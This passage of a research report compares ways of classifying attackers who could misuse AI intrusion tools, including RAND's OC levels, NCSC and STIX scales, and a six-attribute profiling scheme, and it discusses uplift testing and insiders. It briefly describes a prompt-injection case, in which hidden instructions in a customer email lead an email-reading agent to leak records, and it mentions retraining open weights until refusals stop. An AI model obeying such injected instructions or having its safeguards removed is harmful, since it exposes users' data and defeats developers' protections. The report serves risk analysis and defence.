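# Classifying the attackers who could use AI intrusion tools: skill levels, outsiders and insiders

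## What a threat actor classification does, and what AI tools change

An AI intrusion tool is an AI model, or software built around one, that does part or all of the work of breaking into computer systems. One example is an agent that takes a company's name, maps its network, finds flaws in its software, writes code to exploit one of them and moves from the first machine to the rest. Tools close to this already exist. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes attackers who built a framework around Claude Code, the AI developer's programming agent, and used it to do reconnaissance, harvest passwords and collect data while people supervised. Security teams want the same kind of agent to find the holes in their own networks before someone else does, so developers have reason to release it in some form.

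A threat actor classification sorts the people and groups who could misuse an AI intrusion tool into classes, so that an analyst can state for each class what the tool would let its members do and whether the defences have to hold against them. Those who could misuse it include a teenager with no training, a ransomware gang and an intelligence service. They also include a bookkeeper at the target company who already has a password, an engineer at the firm that built the tool, and a tester at a security company whom the developer has cleared to use a version with fewer safeguards.

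### Threat models, intrusions and uplift

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *threat actor* as "an individual or a group posing a threat". This report uses "threat actor" and "attacker" interchangeably to mean a person, group or organisation that could carry out an attack. A threat model describes what someone is protecting, from whom, against which attacks and on what assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google and OpenAI, advises developers to write down their assumptions about the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, the capability of different attackers, and the boundaries of the analysis.

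Developers follow this advice unevenly. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reviewed the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that five did not describe the attacker when discussing cyberattacks. Microsoft's policy mentions a "low-skilled actor", a term that two evaluators may well interpret differently. The policy of Magic, a smaller developer, describes a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and a million dollars on computing. An evaluator can test against this description by recruiting people of that level and giving them that budget.

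The Cyber Kill Chain, a common model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages. The attacker studies the target, prepares the attack code, delivers it to the victim (often by email), exploits a flaw to run it, installs software to keep access, sets up a channel for sending that software commands, and finally carries out the goal, such as stealing data or destroying systems. The stages matter to a classification because attackers get stuck at different ones. Someone who can write a convincing email but cannot exploit a flaw gains a great deal from a tool that exploits flaws and almost nothing from one that writes emails. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems can now support attackers at several of these stages.

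Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with the tool than without it. A randomised trial measures it most directly. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) set 157 people cybersecurity challenges, gave half of them AI models and compared the two groups.

The uplift an analyst measures depends on the baseline. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures uplift from misuse against a world with no generative AI. Amazon's threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum reproduces it, counts only what a model adds beyond other publicly available research or tools. If a rival has already released an equally good model for free, the same agent can show a large uplift on Google's baseline and close to none on Amazon's. Either baseline is defensible, but readers need to know which one the analyst used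 to interpret an uplift figure.

### Skill as a sign of danger

Older classifications were based largely on skill and resources, and treated the attacker's identity and aims as following from these. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, drew up a scale that listed typical actors and goals at each threat level. The top level included nation-state militaries and very capable insurgent or terrorist groups, whose goal was to cripple an organisation's ability to do its work. An older report from the US National Academies distinguished the common hacker from the "high-grade threat", an adversary with the money, staff and technology to run attacks on an industrial scale.

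This shortcut was reasonable because learning to carry an intrusion from first entry to final damage took years, and many of the people who had learned it worked for organisations with budgets and plans. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the skill requirement as a filter that kept out most of the attacker population. Analysts could also use the quality of an intrusion to infer who was behind it, since clumsy work suggested an amateur and elegant work suggested a state.

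A tool that supplies skill weakens the inference in both directions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each kept up campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have taken many skilled operators. The report concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation, but its sample is unusual because it consists of attackers whom Anthropic caught using its own models. The trial by Aguirre and colleagues found mostly statistically insignificant uplift for completing whole attacks, which points the other way. But it tested models from 2025 with safeguards on, and half of the participants who had AI met refusals. The inference can also fail long before the average novice gains much, because if even a modest number of unskilled people can run an intrusion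 that looks expert, an investigator can no longer assume that an expert was behind it.

Shared tools caused this kind of problem well before language models. According to slides from the 2003 Black Hat security conference, different adversaries may do very different things with the same tool, and labelling them by level gives a false sense of security once an exploit becomes widely available. AI adds breadth, because an agent can look for another flaw when the first is closed, whereas a published exploit works on only one.

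### What the tool supplies and what it leaves to the attacker

An AI tool most obviously supplies knowledge. University of Washington's *Adversary's Resources* (2013), a set of cards for thinking through security threats, covers both the expertise adversaries have and the expertise they "have access to". With an AI tool, the second matters more. Some kinds of knowledge are easier to supply than others. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, finds that attacks on industrial equipment still depend on understanding the physical process and the engineering of the particular site. An agent can explain how a control protocol works in general, but how a particular water plant has wired its pumps is harder to supply. Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels* also separates narrow technical skills, such as constructing an exploit, from open-ended jobs, such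 as picking a ransomware victim or laundering the proceeds. A gang needs both, so a tool that is excellent at exploits may still leave it unable to launder the money.

AI tools can supply labour as well as expertise, and for attackers who are already skilled, the labour may matter more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI removes the human bottleneck on launching attacks, and that this matters most when many targets open up at once, such as when a large batch of stolen passwords is posted. A five-person crew could once work through only a fraction of such a list. Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024), a matrix from an AI security company, lists expertise and scale in separate columns. For a cybercrime organisation, more expertise means reaching hardened targets, and more scale means sending tailored phishing messages in bulk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity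 Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) similarly distinguishes two effects on victims, a rise in the number of attacks and a move by the same attackers towards larger and better-defended victims.

AI tools also shorten the time an attacker needs to prepare, though how much depends partly on the operator's skill. Defenders still have to approve, test and install their repairs, and *SoK* identifies these approval cycles and human checks as a structural disadvantage against a faster attacker.

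Another set of Black Hat slides, from 2006, lists time, skills, finance and initial access among an adversary's resources. It separately lists what holds an adversary back, including the perceived chance of detection, the chance of being identified after detection, and the consequences. An AI tool mainly saves an attacker time and supplies skills. It does not give anyone a reason to attack a hospital, or authorised access to one. An outsider who uses a password stolen by an AI agent is still an outsider, because the hospital never gave that person permission. An insider already has permission, and often has a good idea of where the valuable records are.

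Willingness to risk arrest also has to come from the attacker, although AI may affect it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that AI will blur the clues investigators use to trace an attack, such as its timing and how the attacker names files, and that more people will then take the risk. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may have given novices some of the motivation to continue past the first questions of a challenge. Persisting at a task they had already accepted is very different from having a motive for crime, but a classification that treats motive as fixed could miss people who used to give up early.

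### Misusing the tool and stealing it

Analysts often conflate two questions about an intrusion agent: who could use it against other organisations, and who could steal it or its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from the developer. An attacker can misuse the agent through an ordinary account, but stealing it means breaking into a well-defended AI company or having help inside it. A thief gets a copy that runs without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

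The attackers likely to misuse a model can differ from those likely to steal it. In its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google reasons that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from a model are unlikely to pose a serious threat of stealing it, and sets the protection of the weights accordingly. Its section on cyberattacks mentions well-resourced state actors as parties who might want to obtain such a model. Zhang's table of how developers describe the attackers in misuse risks lists "well-resourced state actors" as Google's description for offensive cyber, but in the April 2026 version of Google's framework the phrase is part of the reasoning about theft. A reader of the table could easily conclude that Google's misuse analysis is about states, when its misuse threshold for cyber does not specify an attacker.

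The questions overlap in one case, because the thief may not be the final user. A state service that steals an intrusion agent might gain little from it and then leak it, which would give the teenager the unrestricted version. An analysis of theft that covers only the thief's own use of the weights leaves out this route.

The meaning of "insider" also depends on whether the concern is misuse of a model or theft of its weights. In the misuse of a model against a hospital, the most obvious insider is a hospital employee who can log in to the records system and uses the agent to get further than the job allows. Irregular has a cell for roughly this person, a non-technical actor who gains the expertise to cause harm "given access". In a theft, the insider works for the AI developer and can reach the weights or help somebody who wants them. That person may also be able to misuse the model without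 stealing anything, by running an internal version.

When a developer restricts its strongest cyber capabilities to approved users, an employee of an approved security firm is a further kind of insider. The employee has authorised access to the firm's account and could use the agent to attack the hospital, despite working for neither the hospital nor the developer. Open Risk Manual's *Threat Actor* summarises VERIS, a vocabulary for recording security incidents that classifies actors as external, internal or partner according to their relation to an organisation. Under VERIS, the rogue employee is internal to the security firm, arguably a partner of the developer, and external to the hospital if the firm does no work for it. The statement "insiders are out of scope" is therefore unclear unless its author names the organisation.

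### Four reasons to leave an attacker out

No threat model covers every attacker. Those left out are usually called "out of scope", a label that can stand for very different claims.

A standard may exclude a class of attacker because that attacker gains little from the tool. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives this reason for excluding state programmes that specifically target the company, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, from its standard for protecting model weights. It says further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Supporting such a claim requires measuring uplift for that level of attacker and that capability. Anthropic's standard was a response to possible help with weapons such as biological ones, so its reasoning does not carry over to an intrusion agent without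 new tests. Those tests also have to measure added harm, because a gain of a few per cent in a very destructive operation may do more harm than a doubling of petty fraud. The Frontier Model Forum notes that highly skilled groups may get less immediate value from these tools and could still do great harm.

An author may instead leave an attacker out because another analysis covers that attacker. Google monitors for future risks from insider misuse but requires no additional mitigations, because it considers baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions effective against it. An author who excludes insiders for this reason doesn't have to show that they gain little from the tool, but must identify the other analysis and check that it considers the same person with the same tool. Controls designed for an employee who might copy files may not stop one with an agent that can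 break into other systems.

Sometimes a classification excludes a group of attackers because there is too little data on them. Aguirre and colleagues began their trial because of a significant gap in understanding how the risk is distributed across attackers, particularly those below expert level. Missing data justify at most a provisional exclusion, with a note of what is missing and when the exclusion will be reviewed. If the next revision drops the note, readers may mistake the lack of data for evidence that the group poses no risk.

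A final reason to exclude an attacker is that the defender may be unable to stop them. Designers of internet protocols have made this kind of exclusion for decades. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) generally assumes that the attacker has not already taken over the computers at either end of a connection, because protection in that case is "extraordinarily difficult". *RFC 3552 additions* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) quotes this passage and the qualification that follows it, that designers can still limit the damage. That qualification is a good model for AI tools. An author who excludes an attacker as unstoppable has to show why no available defence would work, and also explain what happens when the attacker succeeds.

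In practice, a developer may treat an attacker as one it cannot stop because stopping it would require too great a sacrifice. Google accepts that states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but it recommends a level of security aimed at insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It argues that automated defence and social adaptation could reduce the effects of a theft, and that stronger protection would slow innovation too much. To justify leaving states out, Google would need evidence about how fast hospitals and other likely victims can adapt, which no test of the model alone can provide.

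## Ranking attackers on a single scale of capability

The shortest way to say which attackers a threat model covers is to rank them by capability and set a cutoff. RAND, a US research organisation, created a scale with five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to stop thieves from copying a model. Google's safety framework and several later works on AI security use this scale.

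| Level and title | People and expertise | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure; no access to the target | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority attacks |
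| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for the insider | Major attack infrastructure and no access; the insider has significant access | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, such as hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
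| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades; state resources as at OC4 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

Each row sets a rough upper limit. An OC2 operation, whoever carries it out, achieves at most about what one capable person could with several weeks and $10,000. Each level also includes, by definition, everything the levels below it can do.

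RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, and the gaps are uneven. From OC2 upwards, the headcount grows tenfold at each step. The budget grows a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. A gang of twenty professionals with $3 million exceeds the maximum for OC3, so an analyst would have to classify its operation as OC4, although the gang has none of the state resources listed for that level.

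*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the 2024 definitions unchanged. It applies the scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which are harder to protect than weights because employees carry them in their heads.

### The levels describe operations

An OC level describes an operation rather than the attacker behind it, so the same attacker can work at several levels. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, and it reserves OC5 for the handful of operations they give the highest priority. A capable hacker group is at OC2 when it sends out untargeted attacks, and at OC3 when it assigns ten people to one victim for several months. The levels' titles are only intuitive examples, and RAND tells readers to follow the definition when a title conflicts with it.

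People nevertheless read the levels as kinds of attacker. Google's framework refers to "RAND OC3 groups" in a sentence that Zhang reproduces. Zhang also introduces the levels as a way to distinguish between adversary groups. Even Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing for RAND, call OC1 the "least capable adversary class". This confusion is easy to fall into because the levels' titles name syndicates and institutions, but it causes mistakes.

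A hospital that decides it can't hold off an OC5 operation can reasonably leave OC5 out of its threat model. But if its security team takes OC5 to mean "the most capable states", it will also leave out those states' routine operations, which are far more numerous and which better defences might stop.

AI intrusion tools make the confusion worse. If an amateur with an agent achieves as much as ten professionals working for months, the operation is OC3 by RAND's wording, even though the person behind it is still an amateur and spent only a few hundred dollars. An analyst who then writes "OC1 actors gain little from this tool" could mean that people who are amateurs without the tool stay close to that level with it, which is a testable claim about uplift, or that OC1 operations are not very capable, which is true by definition. The analyst can avoid the ambiguity by writing about attackers whose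 operations would reach at most OC1 *without* the tool.

### Three other scales

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in January 2024, ranks attackers in a table with three groups. The top group is highly capable states, with strong skills in both AI and hacking and plenty of resources. The middle group has hacking skills but some resource constraints, and consists of other capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised crime. The bottom group consists of less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists.

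This middle group in NCSC's scheme includes both organised crime and capable states, whereas RAND gives famous criminal groups as an example of OC3 and many intelligence agencies as an example of the next level, OC4. The groupings may differ because RAND wanted to know what it would take to keep each kind of operation out, while NCSC wanted to forecast how much AI would help each group over two years.

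That forecast also gives a reason not to assume that uplift follows rank. For malware and exploits, NCSC expected moderate uplift for the bottom group (from a low base), minimal uplift for the middle, and a "realistic possibility" of uplift for the top. For lateral movement (getting from the first compromised machine to others), it expected no uplift for the bottom group and minimal uplift for the other two. The two-year forecast period is over, so these are no longer estimates of what current tools do, but the uneven pattern is still a reason to test each level separately instead of testing one and inferring the rest.

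The grouping has also changed between editions. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, has no table. It keeps the highly capable states and the novices, but for those in between it mostly uses the term "skilled cyber actors", which covers anyone able to adapt an AI model for finding vulnerabilities or to build a dedicated one. It also expects skilled criminals to sell AI tools as a service to novices, so the novices' capability would depend partly on what those criminals choose to sell. The newest edition, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends the projections to 2028. Anyone who borrows the three groups should name the edition they come from and check them against the newest one.

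STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about threats, has a scale for skill alone. Version 2.1 has seven levels of sophistication, which Zhang lists as none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication*, a page from the version 2.0 documentation, describes "none" as a complete novice and "strategic" as an attacker who can influence supply chains so that products reach buyers with vulnerabilities already in them.

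According to the same page, STIX records resources separately because a highly skilled attacker may have very little money, while one with minimal skill may have the resources of an organised crime ring. STIX has another field for the type of attacker, with twelve values that include crime syndicate, nation state and disgruntled insider. As Zhang points out, these labels are meant for sharing reports about attackers, not as a graded scale for setting up tests. A tester can't work out from a label such as "intermediate" how many weeks or dollars to allow.

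*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) bases its method for AI agents on SP 800-30, NIST's guide to risk assessment. The analyst first selects threat sources from a list that includes states, competitors, insiders and accidents, keeping only those with a credible motive and a workable path to the system. The analyst considers capability later, by comparing what the attacker can do with the skill each attack requires. An attacker can therefore be capable enough for one route into a system but not for another.

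Van hamme and colleagues give the example of a one-person booking business whose owner lets an AI agent called OpenClaw read customers' emails. The attacker, whom they rate as low in capability, is a malicious customer who sends a support email with hidden instructions for the agent. To steal other customers' records, the attacker must get the agent to obey and find a way to get the data out. The method finds the easiest route to each of these goals, then uses the likelihood of the harder goal as the likelihood of the whole attack.

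The risk was rated very high. The agent has to read customers' emails to do its job, so the attacker needed little more than a convincing message. Cutting network access for the part of the agent that runs commands did not lower the rating, because the agent could still send the data out by email or chat. Restricting whom the agent could email and filtering links out of its replies lowered the risk to moderate. This is a single case rated by expert judgement, but it clearly shows that a threat model that starts by ruling out all low-capability attackers would have excluded this customer.

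### One attacker on four scales

A hypothetical billing clerk at a hospital is angry about a missed promotion and wants to sell patient records. The clerk has no security training, a few hundred dollars and some free weekends, and can log in to the records system. RAND wrote its levels for AI developers, so applying them here means counting the hospital's staff as the insiders. Later the hospital dismisses the clerk and cancels the login.

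| Scale | Clerk with a login | Same clerk after dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | OC3, as an insider | OC1 |
| NCSC, 2024 edition | Bottom group by skill; no group for insiders | Bottom group |
| STIX | Sophistication "none"; type "disgruntled insider" | Sophistication "none"; a different type, such as "criminal" |
| NIST's method, as Van hamme and colleagues adapt it | An insider with a motive and a path; low capability | Low capability; stays in the analysis only if another path exists |

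On RAND's scale, the clerk drops two levels on the day of the dismissal, although the clerk's skill has not changed. On the other three scales, the clerk's skill is equally low before and after. STIX and NIST's method record the lost login separately, and the NCSC's table has no place for it.

The clerk needs at least two entries, one for skill and one for access. RAND has a point, because an employee who can already open the records is harder to stop than an amateur who can't. But a reader who sees only "OC3" will probably picture ten professionals with a million dollars. An entry of "none" is just as misleading, because it suggests that the clerk poses no threat to a hospital.

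The scales also classify some outsiders differently. In STIX, a gang that has grown rich from fraud but knows little about hacking has minimal sophistication and large resources. The NCSC includes organised crime in its middle group but describes that group's members as skilled, so the gang fits only by name. RAND's title for OC3 also seems to fit, but the definition requires an operation comparable to the work of ten experienced professionals, which the gang can't manage until it hires some. It could also buy an AI agent, which, if good enough, would raise the level of its operations without making its members more skilled.

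### How developers describe the cyber attacker

AI developers mostly describe attackers in their own words. Of the 12 policies in Zhang's survey, which covers policies as of 21 April 2026, seven include some description of a cyber attacker. The policies of Anthropic, Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI do not.

| Developer and date of policy | Wording for offensive cyber |
|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | "a moderately skilled actor", for example someone with undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber |
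| G42, February 2025 | "Even a determined actor" |
| Google, September 2025 | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic, July 2024 | "malicious expert actor"; also a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta, April 2026 | Work that would take "human expert teams one month or more" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "low-skilled actor"; "low-to-medium skilled actor"; "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
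| OpenAI, April 2025 | "unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |

The count of seven is generous, because Google uses its phrase when reasoning about theft, and excluding it leaves six. Meta describes how much expert labour a task would need rather than who would be attacking. Developers also revise these policies often, so anyone quoting the table should check the current text first.

None of the cyber entries uses an OC level, and it would be hard to assign one to most of them. "Professional hackers" could mean one freelancer at OC2, a syndicate at OC3 or the staff of an intelligence agency at OC4. "Determined" describes motive, and "unilateral" presumably means that the attacker acts alone, so neither indicates skill. Microsoft's policy does distinguish skill levels, but the cyber wording that Zhang reproduces doesn't define them. For chemical and biological weapons, the same policy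 ties "medium-skilled" to a STEM education and "expert" to a PhD in a related field.

Magic's undergraduate is the most precisely defined of these attackers but doesn't fit any single level of RAND's scale, where people, money and time increase together. One talented student belongs at OC1 or OC2 by headcount and expertise, while three months and a million dollars belong at OC3. Magic gives the student computing power instead of colleagues, which is realistic for someone using an AI tool.

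Vague descriptions of attackers also leave part of a test's design undecided. Zhang asks whether an evaluator who counts a task as done if any attempt succeeds should give the model five attempts or a hundred. The answer depends on how much money and patience the attacker has, which the term "low-skilled actor" doesn't specify.

### What a single number does well

RAND's scale lets a developer make a short claim, such as "defended up to OC3", that a regulator can compare with another developer's. "Defended against well-resourced actors" is too vague to compare this way. The scale's headcounts and budgets also give critics specific figures to dispute.

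RAND defends fixed levels on similar grounds. It notes that general cybersecurity frameworks have moved towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. This works when an organisation mainly risks its own money. But without a shared way to calibrate, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what strong security requires, and these differences matter much more when a theft would harm the public.

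Unlike a scale made of adjectives, the levels can also be matched to defences. RAND listed 38 ways for an attacker to get closer to a model's weights and consulted experts on how feasible each was at each level, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight were likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and feasible for OC4 or OC5. A developer that has decided to defend only against attackers up to OC3 can therefore leave out measures needed only against those eight. RAND then defined a security level to match each capacity level.

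The experts agreed much more about the ratings for OC1 to OC3 than about those for the two levels above, so the ratings at the top of the scale rest on weaker evidence. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. RAND notes that if many operations at a given level are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score suggests. An AI tool could therefore do a great deal of harm without raising any attacker's level, for example by letting an OC2 attacker try a thousand companies instead of ten.

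A capability scale is informative about attacks that take skill and money, but much less so about attacks that exploit defenders' mistakes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on twenty experts, who considered several routes feasible even at OC1, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, social engineering and leaks through former employees. These routes work mainly because defenders make mistakes. The experts thought tampering with hardware in the supply chain was much harder for attackers at OC1 and OC2.

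### Insiders at OC3

The scale's worst fault is that OC3 groups a disgruntled employee with a crime syndicate. RAND acknowledges that the insider will have much less money and expertise than the ten professionals in its OC3 definition. The insider is placed at OC3 because of their access, so the same rating can reflect either skill or access.

RAND deliberately groups the two because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the specific measures only partly overlap. That reasoning is sound for RAND's own purpose. Its recommendations for OC3 include the measures against both, so a developer that follows them doesn't overlook either. Some measures work against both. For example, if fewer employees can reach the weights, an outsider who has hijacked an employee's account is also less likely to reach them.

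The OC3 scores can mislead when used to describe a single attacker, because RAND's feasibility score for each route reflects whoever in the category is most capable of that attack. For an attack that depends on being trusted inside the building, that could be the employee, and for finding an unknown software flaw, it is probably the syndicate. A reader who combines the strengths in the OC3 column gets an attacker with an employee's access and a syndicate's skills. Such an attacker can exist if an insider and a gang work together, but the scores would be the same even if that had never happened.

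The grouping also breaks the rule that each level can do everything the levels below it can. The billing clerk counts as OC3 but can't do what an ordinary professional hacker does at OC2. An author who relies on the rule might test a tool with OC3 attackers, find little uplift, and conclude that OC2 doesn't need separate testing. If the test subjects were employees with logins, the test wouldn't support that conclusion.

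Testing uplift "at OC3" is ambiguous because the evaluator could recruit either ten professionals or someone like the clerk. The professionals might use an intrusion agent mainly to save labour and attack more companies, while the clerk might use it to do things they lack the skills for, such as getting from the billing records into the rest of the hospital's network. An average of the two results would not accurately measure the uplift for either.

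Leaving a level out causes the opposite problem. Many readers would take "We consider attackers up to OC2" as a statement about sophistication that excludes gangs and spies. It also excludes every employee, however unskilled. RAND's own benchmark for defending against OC2 leaves insiders out, but RAND warns in an accompanying note that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The author can keep most of what is useful in the scale by reserving the OC levels for outsiders and describing insiders separately, by their organisation and the access they start with. For the hospital, this might read "outsiders whose operations would reach at most OC3 without the tool, and hospital employees with a login to the records system, whatever their skill". The clerk then stays in the threat model even if the hospital later lowers the limit for outsiders to OC2.

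## Describing attackers by several attributes

Describing the billing clerk required separate entries for skill and access. Zhang goes further and rates an attacker on six attributes, without combining the ratings into an overall level. Zhang designed the scheme for people who test AI models before release, and meant it to work for both cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

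| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, technical sophistication with AI | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Runs and controls own copy of a model | Builds tools and automated workflows around a model | Changes the model's weights | Does what the field thought impossible |
| P, prior domain knowledge | None | Knows the concepts, can follow instructions | Some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Carries out and troubleshoots the work alone | Intuitive mastery |
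| C, organisational capacity | One person, or 2 to 4 sharing all tasks | 4 to 12 people, informal leader | 12 to 30, defined roles | 30 to 100, central command | 100 or more, keeps knowledge when people leave |
| I, operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Restricted or institutional access | Self-controlled and purpose-built | Large-scale, sustained facilities | (no fifth tier) |
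| F, financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| T, time horizon | Under 24 hours | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

A finished profile is a list of codes. The clerk's would be roughly [S1, P1, C1, I2, F1, T4], assuming a few months of free weekends. After the clerk is dismissed, only the infrastructure code changes, from I2 to I1, whereas on RAND's scale the clerk falls from OC3 to OC1. An author who is unsure can give a range, such as T1 to T3 for anyone who would give up within a month.

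### Skill with AI and skill at hacking

"Technical sophistication" here means skill with AI. Hacking skill falls under "prior domain knowledge," which Zhang defines as expertise the attacker has independent of what AI can provide. Most security people would take technical sophistication to mean hacking skill, as it does in STIX, whose scale Zhang adapted for these tiers.

The distinction matters because an AI intrusion tool supplies hacking knowledge but not always the skill needed to get the most out of the tool. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a capable model trained to refuse to attack real targets. A machine-learning engineer who has never broken into anything, at [S4, P1], can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and so gain the hacking knowledge they lacked. A veteran hacker who has only used chatbots, at [S1, P4], can't retrain the model and has less need of its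 knowledge. A single skill rating might put both in the middle, even though the release adds far more to what the engineer can do.

If the developer instead ships a ready-made agent with weak safeguards, AI skill hardly matters, and someone at [S1, P1] could use it as well as the engineer could. An evaluator therefore has to specify in what form attackers would get the tool. Zhang recommends that testers decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities based on the attacker's S tier, using clever prompts for S1 and retraining for S4.

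### Evidence for the money and time tiers

Zhang set the money thresholds by looking for clusters in what attackers have spent, then checked them against the prices of computing, malware and laboratory equipment. Most of the spending data concern terrorism. Oftedal (2015), in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, reviewed 40 cells and estimated that three quarters of their plots cost less than $10,000. The higher tiers depend on a few famous cases. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 money, which puts them in F3. The Conti ransomware gang is in F4, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made sarin, is in F5 with about $69 million. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary.

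These figures record what attacks cost, but the attribute is supposed to measure how much money the attacker has available. The two can differ a lot for criminals, because a ransomware gang can put the money from each successful attack into the next one.

For time, Zhang relies on *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, in which Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues studied how long terrorists in the United States prepared. The median was 108 days, and the quartiles break at 20, 95 and 285 days. Zhang describes these quartiles as the scaffold for the tiers, but none of the boundaries match, because the tiers break at a day, a week, a month and six months. Zhang also reports that 272 of 1,360 cases, or a fifth, had usable dates. But the 1,360 are court cases, which concerned 563 incidents, so Smith and colleagues had dates for almost half the incidents.

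The cyber evidence on time horizon is dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before being noticed. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, gives a global median of 14 days for 2025. In the breakdown that Zhang uses, the victim discovered about 42% of intrusions within a week and about 12% only after six months. Dwell time leaves out preparation, which Zhang's definition of time horizon includes. It also depends on the defender, since an intruder who planned to stay for a year but was spotted on the third day has a dwell time of three days.

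Zhang accepts that the terrorism and cyber data cover different phases of an attack and treats both as rough proxies. Attackers also vary widely around the median of 14 days. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes criminals who prioritise speed, and espionage groups and insiders who prioritise staying hidden. The median for espionage was 122 days. An analyst can use Zhang's thresholds as conventions, because any fixed numbers make profiles easier to compare, but shouldn't cite them as findings about how hackers behave.

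### A criminal group of five

Zhang's worked example for cyberattacks is a group of five criminals who want money, coded [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2]. They have an informal leader, buy exploit tools on the market and rent infrastructure. They know little about their targets and want to be paid soon.

Zhang concludes that AI would help this group mainly by filling gaps in its knowledge, for example by researching a target or explaining a vulnerability. An evaluation should therefore run over several continuous sessions and measure whether the model speeds up that research and lowers the expertise needed for particular attacks. Zhang's other example, a radicalised microbiology graduate working alone, needs a different test, in which people with real expertise get help with planning. The phrase "moderately capable actors" would cover both profiles and obscure why they need different tests.

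The codes also specify details that Zhang leaves open. P2 means that the participants know the concepts of hacking and can follow instructions but couldn't plan an intrusion themselves. C2 means that they work together, and T2 means that they have at most a week. Under S3, they may connect the model to other software and let it work through many steps unattended. Under F3, they have at least $50,000 to spend. Zhang cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they could use more tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. A test that spends $200 on tokens could therefore badly underestimate what this group would achieve.

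Zhang suggests a different test, which relies on benchmarks of knowledge retrieval. People who can build automated workflows and pay to run them are more likely to set an agent to work on the attack than to ask it questions. A question-and-answer benchmark would suit a group at S1 better.

Some of the codes also conflict with the description. Zhang calls the group's fluency with AI "intermediate", which is the name of S2, but codes it as S3. An evaluator who followed the description would let participants run their own copy of a model. One who followed the code would also let them build an agent around it, and could easily find a much larger gain.

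The group's infrastructure is coded I3, for infrastructure the attacker controls, although the group rents it. Under Zhang's rule, resources that a third party can withdraw belong at I2. Zhang also lists commercially available computing under I1, so an analyst could defend any of the three codes for a rented server.

Zhang defines the knowledge attribute as expertise in hacking, but the group's description is "limited target-specific domain knowledge". Five experienced hackers who had never studied a hospital would fit that description and still be P4. The microbiologist's code also doesn't match the profile, because it is S2 but the person has barely gone beyond consumer chatbots, which is S1.

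### Whether two analysts would agree

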